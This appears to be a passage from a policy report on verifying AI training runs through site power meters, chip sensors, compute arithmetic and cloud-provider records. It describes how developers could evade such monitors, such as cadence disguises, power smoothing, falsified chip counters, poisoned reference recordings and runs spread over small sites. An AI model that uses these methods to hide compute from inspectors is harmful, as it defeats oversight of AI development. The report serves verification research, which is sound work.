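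Grid operators are better placed, but their control rooms are not set up to detect training runs. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) notes that an operator watching three substations with data centers sees three independent alarm panels, even if one training job is driving the load at all three. It proposes an index of how much of the load variation across the substations follows a single common pattern. For three substations, the index would be one third if their loads varied independently and close to 1 if they varied together. The index could expose a run that a developer had divided among nearby campuses. It would work less well for clusters that train separately for many steps before exchanging results, because their loads would not rise and fall together.

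### Tracking the cadence

Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) is the most thorough test of whether a meter at the site boundary could detect training. It uses a simulated data center because no suitable measurements of a real one were available. One training run takes 90% of the peak AI power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs (short training runs that adapt an existing model) share the rest. The comparison simulation replaces the main run with inference but keeps the small jobs, so the detector can't succeed just by finding any rhythm in the power draw.

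Kimpson and colleagues use Ko and Zhu's model of training, but let the frequency drift around its starting value, because in real runs one overheated chip or congested link slows all the others for seconds or hours. Ko and Zhu had no model of inference, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own and deliberately made it noisy, with more power than training in the relevant frequency band.

A simple test for a sharp peak at one frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady cadence, but only 59% when the cadence typically wandered by 0.1 hertz and 23% at 0.4 hertz. The new detector follows the peak as it moves, using a technique from passive sonar and gravitational-wave searches, where it is also used to find a faint, wandering tone in noise.

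The detector divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame it calculates how much of the variation in power falls in each of 23 narrow frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. It then looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one bin in each, and gives the path a score:

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

N is the number of frames, and kⱼ is the bin the path occupies in frame j. L is the contrast, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the power in that bin to the median power of all bins in the same frame. The second sum counts how many bins the path moves between frames, and λ, which the researchers set to 1, is the penalty for each bin moved. A path scores well if it stays in high-contrast bins and moves little between frames. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for such problems, finds the best path without trying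 all of them.

A training run produces a bright line that one slow path can follow, while inference produces scattered bright spots, and the penalties for jumping between them cancel the gain in contrast. In the researchers' example, an inference trace scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91 for classifying a trace as training. A path that never moved would reach that threshold if its bins averaged about 2.5 times the median power.

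With that threshold, 1% of five-minute windows without the main training run caused a false alarm. The tracker detected every simulated run when the cadence wandered by up to 0.4 hertz, and 96% of them at the largest drift, 1.5 hertz. Its detection rate was always within four percentage points of the best any test could achieve on the same data. It also detected every run when the main job drew as little as 20% of the power.

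The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averaging, detection fell to 32%, because each reading then covers a whole one-second cycle and the high and low halves cancel. The rack sensors in the GB200 cluster average over one second, so the owner's ordinary logs probably wouldn't show this cycle. A phasor measurement unit reports more than fast enough.

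### Disguise and false alarms

A developer could try to hide a run by disguising its cadence. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight types of disguise in 46 combinations of type and strength, and the tracker still detected at least 95% of windows in 43 of them. The most effective disguise they found hid 73% of five-minute windows.

An inspector would have to watch for much longer than five minutes, because a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window means about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. A combined test therefore keeps a running total of the evidence from all the windows, and an innocent site should set it off only once in a thousand times. In 2,000 simulated days without the main training run, it raised three alarms. Against the best disguise, it caught 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. It would have missed nearly all of the other 13% however long it ran.

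The 13% figure is an average over 200 randomly drawn runs. A developer that knew how the detector worked would not choose its run at random, so it might do better than that average.

The disguise didn't slow the chips, but the model learned less from each operation, so the developer needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. A cluster that would otherwise finish in 97 days would take about 187. The researchers measured this on a model with only 30 million weights, and the penalty could be quite different for large training runs. A well-funded developer might also accept it.

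These results are all based on simulated power. Ko and Zhu took their numbers from published measurements, but they could not check the result against a whole facility because facility power records are proprietary. The false-alarm rate depends on the inference model, which nobody has compared with real traces. An inspector would have to reset the threshold at each site, using periods known to be free of training. A run that repeats once every ten seconds falls below the search band's lower limit of 0.3 hertz, although an inspector could extend the band by using longer frames.

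Workloads other than training can also have a regular cadence. Bulk jobs that run a model over a large set of documents repeat similar steps, as do some scientific programs. The power-management loop on an A100 produces a spectral line between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz. Gravitational-wave observatories keep lists of the lines that their instruments produce and discard matching signals, and an inspector could do the same for a data center. The tracker will also find any small training runs that an agreement allows, and the cadence doesn't show how much compute a run has used.

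### Power smoothing

The most serious problem for a meter at the site boundary is equipment that companies are installing for other reasons. Large swings can damage a site's own electrical equipment and destabilize the grid, so operators try to flatten them. They have several ways to do it:

- **Batteries.** Ordinary backup batteries store only minutes of power, and their makers didn't design them for constant cycling. Dedicated installations store more, though *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) says that controlling them well enough is still an open problem.
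- **Rack power supplies.** EasyRider spreads a change that takes milliseconds over 30 seconds or more, so the grid sees a gradual slope.
- **Chip firmware and capacitors.** Nvidia's firmware can slow the rise in power and has a "power burner" mode for managing the fall, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026). Supercapacitors can absorb swings shorter than a second.
- **Software.** The operators of the GB200 cluster ran meaningless calculations on the chips during the pauses. They report that this removed the training pulses completely and slowed the real work by less than 3%.

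The GB200 result matters most because it comes from a working cluster and the overhead was small. A boundary meter at a similar site might record a nearly flat load during pretraining. Developers with the largest clusters have the strongest reasons to smooth their power draw, and rules such as Southern Company's give them another. Boundary meters may therefore work best on mid-sized clusters whose power swings cause no problems.

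If a developer uses a battery to flatten a training run's power draw, an inspector can put a meter on the battery itself. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the battery has to charge and discharge at the training cadence, which the meter would record. They did not model storage large enough to hide the load entirely. If the smoothing happens inside the racks or on the chips, the inspector has to measure closer to the chips, which requires more access.

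### Measurements on single chips

Three studies have tested sensors at the chip on real hardware. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses the counters built into Nvidia chips, which report quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses a current probe clamped around the cable that powers one H200. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses a similar probe on an H200, but to check whether the work matched what the operator had declared. The table compares the three studies with the simulated meter.

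| Study | Readings per second | Tested on | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues (site meter) | 20 | Simulated data center | Detected in at least 96% of five-minute windows | 87% of runs caught within a day |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1 | Nine models of Nvidia chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 10 million | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
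| Kimpson | About 200,000 | One H200 | At least 99.9% of windows flagged | At least 99.9% of windows flagged |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies used different workloads and disguises. Kimpson's tests, for instance, leave out the disguise that was hardest to detect in the two earlier studies.

Rahman and Tajdari have the broadest evidence, with 1,404 runs of 162 workloads. Their classifier, a program that learned from labeled examples, was usually more than 90% accurate when they trained it on one model of data-center chip and tested it on another. But the developer's own software reads the counters, so a developer that owns its machines could report false values or replay a recording of permitted work. The method therefore needs tamper-proof hardware that doesn't yet exist. It is better suited to a cloud company checking its tenants, who don't control the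 underlying machines.

A probe on the cable avoids that problem because it belongs to the inspector. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the power draw of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work in five-second samples, and tested the classifier on models it had not encountered. They found that training stands out mainly when the chip updates the model's weights. Memory speed limits that step, so the chip's power drops sharply for a moment. This signal comes from a single chip and doesn't depend on thousands of chips working in sync. The four disguises they tried cut training speed by 28–69%. The method requires physical access to the machines and probably a continuous presence on site.

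Kimpson's method needs no examples of forbidden work. The inspector first records the chip's current while it does what the operator has declared, which in the experiment was answering requests and sitting idle. A program learns the patterns in those recordings and raises an alarm when the current departs from them. Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training, lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among ordinary requests, and the program detected all of them with a median delay of 3 seconds.

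The monitor also raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time and spent less than half an hour answering requests. Even at that rate, monitors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to sample chips or combine their readings. Even a correct alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, which could be because of an honest mistake or a new product.

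The method depends on the first recording, called the reference. When Kimpson left idle periods out of it, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, so an inspector would quickly realize that something was missing. A corrupted reference is more dangerous. If the operator trains a model while the inspector is recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and then raise no alarm during hidden runs. Inspectors would therefore need to control the chip during the recording and afterwards test the monitor with work they know to be training. They would also need to record on several days, because when Kimpson took the reference from a single run of ordinary requests, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

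## From a data center to a training run

Most outsiders cannot measure a rival's power supply directly, so they work from an estimate of a site's megawatts to the largest training run it could support. The arithmetic is simple, but it assumes that one developer uses every chip on the site for a single run, which is rarely the case.

### What one gigawatt could train

Take a site with 1 gigawatt of IT power, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2, and suppose that it contains only Nvidia GB200s. Each chip draws up to about 1,200 watts, which Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.74 raises to about 2,090, and counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. At 35% utilization:

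chips = 1,000,000,000 watts / (1,200 watts × 1.74) ≈ 479,000

peak speed = 479,000 × 2.53 ≈ 1.21 million H100-equivalents ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

training compute in 90 days = 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s × 35% × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The site would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 33 hours, a little under a day and a half.

The 35% is optimistic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for pretraining to estimate the cost of two Chinese developers' runs. Those figures are for the H800, which has slower memory and links than the H100, so a developer with better hardware might do better. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes 30% for a hypothetical run on GB200s. The total above also assumes 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier runs use. A 16-bit run would reach only half that total.

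The type of chip changes the answer about as much as the utilization does. This table applies Epoch AI's power and speed figures for four kinds of chip to the same gigawatt:

| Chips on the site | H100-equivalents | Hours to 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% | FLOP in 90 days at 35% | FLOP in 90 days at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.21 million | 33 | 6.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Google TPUs (average of recent models) | 1.01 million | 40 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |
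| Amazon Trainium2 | 754,000 | 53 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Nvidia H100 | 688,000 | 58 | 3.7 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |

The 90-day totals differ by a factor of four, though even the smallest is 16 times 10²⁶. The overhead estimate adds a smaller error. The 1.74 includes a factor of 1.14 for equipment outside the servers, which Epoch AI thinks could be anywhere from 1.00 to 1.35, so the site might hold between 404,000 and 546,000 GB200s.

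A company that announces "a gigawatt" may also mean the whole facility's power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a one-gigawatt facility would have 714 megawatts for computing, which would reduce every total in the table by 29%. Epoch AI estimates a 10% chance that OpenAI meant facility power when it reported a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI estimated the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 from the size of the cluster and the length of time it ran. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. Multiplying the low figures together, and then the high ones, gives 3.6 million to 16.5 million chip-days, or about 2 × 10²⁶ to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% utilization. The true uncertainty is somewhat narrower, since both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. The images helped Epoch AI estimate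 the number of chips but could not have shown the training dates, which it put at roughly May to September 2024.

That estimate was possible because Epoch AI knew which run to look for. Without that knowledge, an observer has only the ceiling, which can be far too high. Anthropic probably had more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilization. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the ceiling was more than fifty times too high for those models.

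### Who uses the site

Cloud companies own most of the large sites and rent much of the capacity to developers. Epoch AI says the arrangement for any given data center is often secret, and it marks some of the users it lists as speculative. Even when it knows the user, it may not know how much of the site that user has.

Uncertainty about who uses one campus can substantially change an estimate of a developer's training compute. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Trainium campus in Indiana had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and its campus in Mississippi had about 200,000. Press reports widely described the Indiana campus as built for Anthropic. At least one industry analyst says the Mississippi campus is also for Anthropic, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is probably its only user. Including Mississippi raises the most compute Anthropic could train with at the two campuses by more than 40%.

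A data center's tenants can also change without any visible change to the site. A rival that had followed the fight over xAI's turbines in Memphis would have known a great deal about Colossus 1 and would naturally have credited its chips to xAI. But by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. At 35% utilization, Colossus 1 could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under six days. Anyone still counting it as xAI's would have overestimated xAI's compute and underestimated Anthropic's.

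In this case the companies' finances revealed the tenant. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing includes deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 with SpaceX, which now owns xAI. But knowing the tenant may not be enough, because the prospectus also describes software Anthropic has built to assign work to chips across its cloud providers, which supply Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips. A campus that trains a model one month could serve customers the next.

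Anthropic also plans to lease data centers more directly. Its partners will secure the land, power and buildings and run the sites, so their names, not Anthropic's, will probably be on the permits.

Google and Meta own most of the hardware they use, but they divide it among several businesses. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers and also runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Search, advertising and other internal uses take some of the rest. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, uses slightly less than half of the company's total. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its compute for frontier AI and half for recommending posts and advertisements. Meta has since shifted toward frontier AI and begun renting from cloud providers, so that split is a poor guide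 to how it uses its sites now.

The leading labs use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About 12 million were operating worldwide if newly sold chips take two quarters to install, or about 16 million if they take one. The three companies therefore used 20–30% of the total. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab may have used another 15% or so.

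These are shares of compute, and the largest sites probably serve the leading labs more often than small ones do, since few other customers could use a gigawatt. But an observer who finds an anonymous 50-megawatt AI data center should start by assuming that it probably belongs to none of the five.

### How much of a developer's compute trains models

Even if the observer has identified the tenant correctly, the tenant also needs chips to serve customers, run experiments, generate synthetic data and train models it never releases. The final training run, which produces the released version of a model, is usually a small part of the tenant's total computing.

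Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. About a tenth of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of its released models. The estimates rely on reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Epoch AI also had to guess part of the research figure, because the documents listed $1 billion as the year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". It assumed two years and counted $2 billion.

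Denain and Wu used the listing documents of two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found the same pattern as at OpenAI. Over the year or so they examined, final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in R&D compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share is sensitive to the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their compute on final runs, since they can copy what works and skip some experiments, but three companies are too few to tell.

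These shares measure spending rather than operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. Under this method, a large run also counts as research if the company never released the model. A rival that fears being overtaken would care about that run as much as any other.

More recent figures separate R&D from inference but don't separate final training runs from other R&D. Reporting on Anthropic's finances gives $4.1 billion for training in 2025, and Epoch AI infers another $2.7 billion for inference, so R&D was about 60% of the two combined. For OpenAI in the same year, Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for R&D, and press reports put the company's total cloud bill at $16.3 billion. R&D's share would then be 55%, down from more than 70% a year earlier. The sources differ,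 but the share would be expected to fall as a company's customers multiply.

A site can host a large run despite these percentages, because they are annual averages and a final run is concentrated in a few months. OpenAI had roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 400,000 at the end of 2024. If its fleet grew at a steady percentage rate, it had about 200,000 in the middle of 2024, when it was training GPT-4.5. The 40,000 to 100,000 chips in that run were therefore between a fifth and a half of its fleet, even though final runs were only about 7% of its compute spending for the year.

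Even a small share of a very large site's compute is a large amount. If the user of the 1-gigawatt site spent 60% of its compute on R&D and a tenth of that on final runs, those runs would total about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP over a year, enough for sixteen runs of 10²⁶. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that data centers keep a register of what their chips do, so that inspectors can check whether enough chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. Using the whole site, a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take 33 of the 2,160 hours in 90 days, so the register would have to account for more than 98% of the chip-hours in that period to rule one out.

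### One run on several sites

A training run can also exceed the ceiling for one site, because a developer can divide the run among several. The usual method is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes a share of every batch of training data in proportion to its number of chips. It uses that share to calculate a gradient, which indicates how to adjust the model's weights. The sites then pass their gradients around a ring, combine them, and make the same update to their copies of the model before starting the next batch.

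Cluster owners already divide training runs among machines in one building. Dividing a run among distant sites depends on whether they can exchange gradients fast enough. Epoch AI analyzed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run divided among 23 sites between Illinois, Pennsylvania and Georgia. Each site would be beside a gas plant with spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometers of fiber would connect them. The run would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP over about 100 days to train a model with 72 trillion weights.

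Epoch AI calculates that each batch would take about 4.8 seconds to process, and it allows a quarter of a second for exchanging gradients. At 16 bits per weight, the gradients come to about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits, which take 0.19 seconds to send on a link that carries 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second. The distance adds 24 milliseconds, bringing the total to about 0.22 seconds. Even if the chips did nothing else during each exchange, the run would last only about five days longer.

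A link of 6 petabits per second has thirty times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. The required bandwidth is proportional to the model's size. With the same timing, a model of 2 trillion weights, the size of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, would need about 170 terabits per second, less than MAREA can carry.

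The calculation depends most on batch size. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size the extra data improves training very little. Epoch AI extrapolates from published experiments to a batch of 1.1 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), while the Chinese developer DeepSeek used at most 63 million for its V3 model. With 63-million-token batches, the hypothetical cluster would process each batch in under 0.3 seconds and spend nearly as long on each exchange. This case is pessimistic, because DeepSeek trained on far less text and the useful batch size grows with the amount of data, but it suggests that the five-day figure could be several times too low.

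There is good evidence that leading developers already split training runs across nearby buildings, but less evidence that they do so over long distances. Google divided its training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby data center buildings. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, but as a test. Microsoft has described a plan to use a network of large AI data centers "to enable large-scale distributed training" across regions. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power, because long links add points of failure and building fiber across state lines requires many permits. It thinks they would use dispersed sites mainly for runs above 10 gigawatts.

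Because one run can span several sites, the safer upper limit on a rival's largest run is the combined capacity of all its sites with fast enough links between them, not the capacity of its largest site. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's Indiana campus alone could have done about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, and the company's whole fleet at least twice that. The larger figure probably overstates what one pretraining run could use, because the fleet mixes chips of three designs. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that trend is a reasonable first guess at how fast the largest runs could grow.

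The network linking the sites is also a clue. An ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second could synchronize only about 560 million model weights per second, so sites that exchange gradients at every step need dedicated fiber. Installing it leaves traces, because somebody has to order the fiber, get permits and dig trenches, usually beside highways. A developer could avoid these traces by exchanging results less often, but training would be somewhat less efficient.

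*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that without limits on training, large runs will mostly take place in a few large data centers, because that is easiest. If an agreement forbids large runs, anyone who cheats will probably spread the run over many small sites. The largest site is therefore a fair guide to a competitor's training runs, but a poor one if the competitor has promised to stop.

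### Where training shades into inference

The calculations so far assume that chips either train a model or run one. That was roughly true when pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, as it did when the European Union drafted its AI Act. An article by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter describes several newer methods that improve a model by running another model, or by running the same model many times.

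Reinforcement learning is the largest of these. It consists mostly of inference, which uses only a small fraction of the chips' peak speed. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. At 5%, the gigawatt site would need almost ten days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 33 hours for pretraining. An observer who assumed pretraining would overestimate the operations performed, but might still underestimate how much the model had improved. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. Epoch AI thinks the extra training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, although OpenAI has not published the figure.

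The developer must also train the reward models that score the model's attempts at tasks, which can require generating and grading millions of answers. Rules that add up the compute used in pretraining and later training usually omit this work.

Synthetic data raises a similar problem, since developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model, generating the data took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget, though Epoch AI calls that an extreme case. Counting this compute can push a run over a legal threshold. For example, if a developer spent 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on training and data generation made up a quarter of the total, the total would be about 1.07 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to cross a 10²⁶ threshold. The EU's AI Act counts synthetic data generation, while the Biden administration's executive order on AI, since revoked, did not.

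In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher". The student's abilities depend partly on the compute used to train the teacher and generate its output, but most rules count only the student's training run. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. An observer could detect and correctly measure such a small run and still badly misjudge the resulting model.

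The teacher model may also belong to another developer. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. If the accusation is true, part of the computing behind MiniMax's models ran on chips that Anthropic rents. Anyone watching those data centers would have correctly concluded that Anthropic was serving a customer.

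One proposal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* tries to restore the border physically. Inspectors would let small groups of chips, perhaps 128, communicate quickly within the group but only very slowly with anything outside it. Each group could still receive questions and send back text, but the groups could not exchange gradients, so they could not pretrain a large model together. The limit would do much less to prevent the methods described here, because attempts at tasks, synthetic data and a teacher model's answers are also mostly text. Reinforcement learning requires sending the groups an updated copy of the model from time to time, so a strict limit would slow it down, but a developer could send updates less often and keep going.

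## Cloud providers as witnesses

Much of the uncertainty about a rival's largest run comes from not knowing who uses a site and for how long. When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider knows both because it sets up the machines and bills for them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes that governments use these providers to check what AI developers report about their training. A competing developer could use this information too, if the provider were willing and allowed to share some of it.

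### What a provider sees

A tenant that wants to train a large model has to tell the provider how many chips it needs, what type, how they should be linked, and for how long, because the provider can't reserve the machines otherwise. Once the job starts, the provider monitors power and network traffic to catch failures, and it meters the data going in and out. The judgments about disguise in this table mostly follow Heim and colleagues.

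| Record | What it shows about a run | Can the tenant disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved and how they are connected | The largest run the cluster could support | Almost impossible |
| Hours of use | The earliest possible start and latest possible end | Almost impossible |
| Power draw and traffic between machines | Whether the chips work in step, and since when | Yes, at a cost in speed |
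| Traffic into and out of the cluster | Whether machines elsewhere may be taking part | Yes, by adding irrelevant traffic |
| Activity inside each chip, which only some providers collect | Roughly how many operations the chips performed | Yes, at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and training settings | What the run is for | Providers don't collect these |

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, and found that they often already collect technical records to improve their service. Pretraining should stand out in those records, because the chips exchange data in a regular pattern for weeks and send little to the internet. A provider that saw this pattern begin could probably date the start of a run to within a day. These records could show whether Anthropic kept its promise not to start pretraining before January.

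How much a provider can see depends on how the tenant rents. Often the provider's management software runs underneath the tenant's and can read the chips' counters. In a "bare metal" rental, the tenant controls all the software on the machine and the provider controls only the network. A developer renting a whole campus can probably insist on bare metal, but the provider would still have power and traffic records.

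A provider can also estimate a tenant's total compute more precisely than an outside analyst can. It knows exactly how many chips the tenant rented and for how many days, so only utilization is uncertain. If the provider can read the chips' counters, it can measure utilization too.

### What a provider doesn't see

A provider normally has no access to a tenant's code or data unless it needs them to keep the cluster running or is legally required to look. It can therefore recognize a large synchronized job without knowing whether the job is the tenant's next product, a failed experiment or a safety study. Reinforcement learning is even harder to recognize.

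The evidence that software can sort jobs reliably is limited. Heim and colleagues cite programs that were 95% accurate at identifying which of ten model designs an AI job used, based on data from more than 3,000 jobs at an MIT computing center. Researchers mostly produced such data by running their own jobs on a few types of hardware, and real customers' work is more varied. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

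A provider can't determine a model's final training compute. The total compute a tenant uses on the provider's chips is an upper limit on any single run there, but the tenant may have done part of the model's training elsewhere.

Bills can also mislead. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes its three largest cloud suppliers minimum sums whether or not it uses the capacity, and pays as they deliver it. Its payments therefore show when capacity arrived, but the invoice could be the same whether a cluster was idle or busy.

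A tenant could choose to prove more about a run. Many recent chips, including the H100, have a sealed area where code can run without the machine's owner seeing it. The chip can then sign a statement about what ran there, such as which safety test the tenant performed. Heim and colleagues consider this promising, but nobody had fully tested it on commercial workloads when they wrote.

### Who hosts whom

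Anthropic rents almost everything. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, notes that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Its known hosts, including some whose capacity is not yet ready, are:

| Host | Reported commitment | Other ties to Anthropic, or circumstances |
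|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Owns 13.7%, resells Claude, develops Gemini |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | Owns xAI, a rival developer |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Owns 14.7%, resells Claude, sells rival AI |
| Nscale | $45 billion over six years | Campus in West Virginia still at the planning stage in August |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Resells Claude, agreed to buy Anthropic stock, owns part of OpenAI |
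| Rum Group | $13.7 billion over six years | Began in social media |
| Volta | $10 billion over six years | Launched about a week before the deal |

The minimum sums come from Sean, and the SpaceX figure comes from Anthropic's IPO prospectus. The other figures come from Hsiao (2026), *Anthropic reportedly commits US$45 billion to Nscale for AI computing capacity*; The Information, *Anthropic Strikes $13.7 Billion Compute Deal With Trump-Linked Rum Group*; and Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*. The list changes quickly. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the minimum owed to Amazon, Google and Microsoft was $269 billion when Anthropic first filed its prospectus on October 26. A week later it was $276 billion.

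Contract values are a poor guide to how much compute a developer uses for training. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes the rush of deals to unexpected demand for Anthropic's products Claude Code and Cowork, which means much of the capacity is probably for serving customers. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom. Either amount would be enough for several very large training runs at once.

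OpenAI also uses several cloud providers. It long relied on Microsoft, now uses Oracle's campus at Abilene, and signed large contracts with CoreWeave and Amazon in 2025.

Google, Meta and xAI train mainly on hardware they own. In China, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent run their own clouds. No outside host can confirm what these companies do on their own machines. Under a pact that relied on cloud providers, Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore be checked much more closely than Google or xAI, and Anthropic would have good reason to object.

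The companies that host Anthropic's computing may also see less of it in future. If Anthropic leases whole data centers and installs its own machines, the landlord will know how much power the building uses but perhaps not how the chips are connected or what traffic passes between them.

### The case for attestation

An attestation is a statement by a party with direct knowledge to someone without it. Cloud providers are attractive sources of attestations because they are separate companies from the developers that rent from them and already keep most of the necessary records. Banks play a similar role in fighting money laundering, because they must verify customers' identities and report suspicious payments.

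Heim and colleagues describe how a cloud provider could identify frontier training runs. The provider would list the few hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model, and collect examples of what different jobs look like on them. It would verify the identity of anyone who rents one and ask what they intend to do. Software would then compare the customer's declaration with the power and traffic records, and staff would look into the doubtful cases. The provider would not have to hand over all of this information, and might contact the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

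The US government began building part of this system, then stopped. In early 2024, under the Biden administration's executive order on AI, the Commerce Department proposed rules requiring US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and report any that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Commerce had not finalized the rules when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The identity checks also had a basis in an order Trump signed in January 2021, so Commerce could still revive them without new legislation.

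Even in force, the rules would have done little to help one American developer monitor another, because they covered only foreign customers and sent the reports to the government. They would have been more useful for monitoring the Chinese developers that reportedly rent advanced chips in Southeast Asia, at least when the provider or reseller was subject to US law.

### Providers with a stake in the answer

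The main objection to relying on providers is that the largest ones are not neutral. After Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, Amazon and Google together owned about 28% of the company. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) valued the cloud companies' stakes at over $300 billion at the listing price. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its share to 23.8% if it converted them all, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Rijo notes that in one quarter of 2026 Amazon booked more income from its Anthropic investment than it earned from advertising.

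If Amazon were asked whether Anthropic had broken a promise to delay a training run, a truthful "yes" could cost Amazon billions of dollars on its Anthropic shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its "strategic business partners" mostly hold non-voting stock, which limits their influence over when Anthropic trains. Their money is still at stake, however. In 2024, Heim and colleagues saw "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such partnerships, and the stakes have grown greatly since then.

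Anthropic owes its hosts the minimum payments even if the chips are idle, so a delayed run doesn't reduce their guaranteed income. This removes one motive for the hosts to lie, though they could still lose sales above the minimum.

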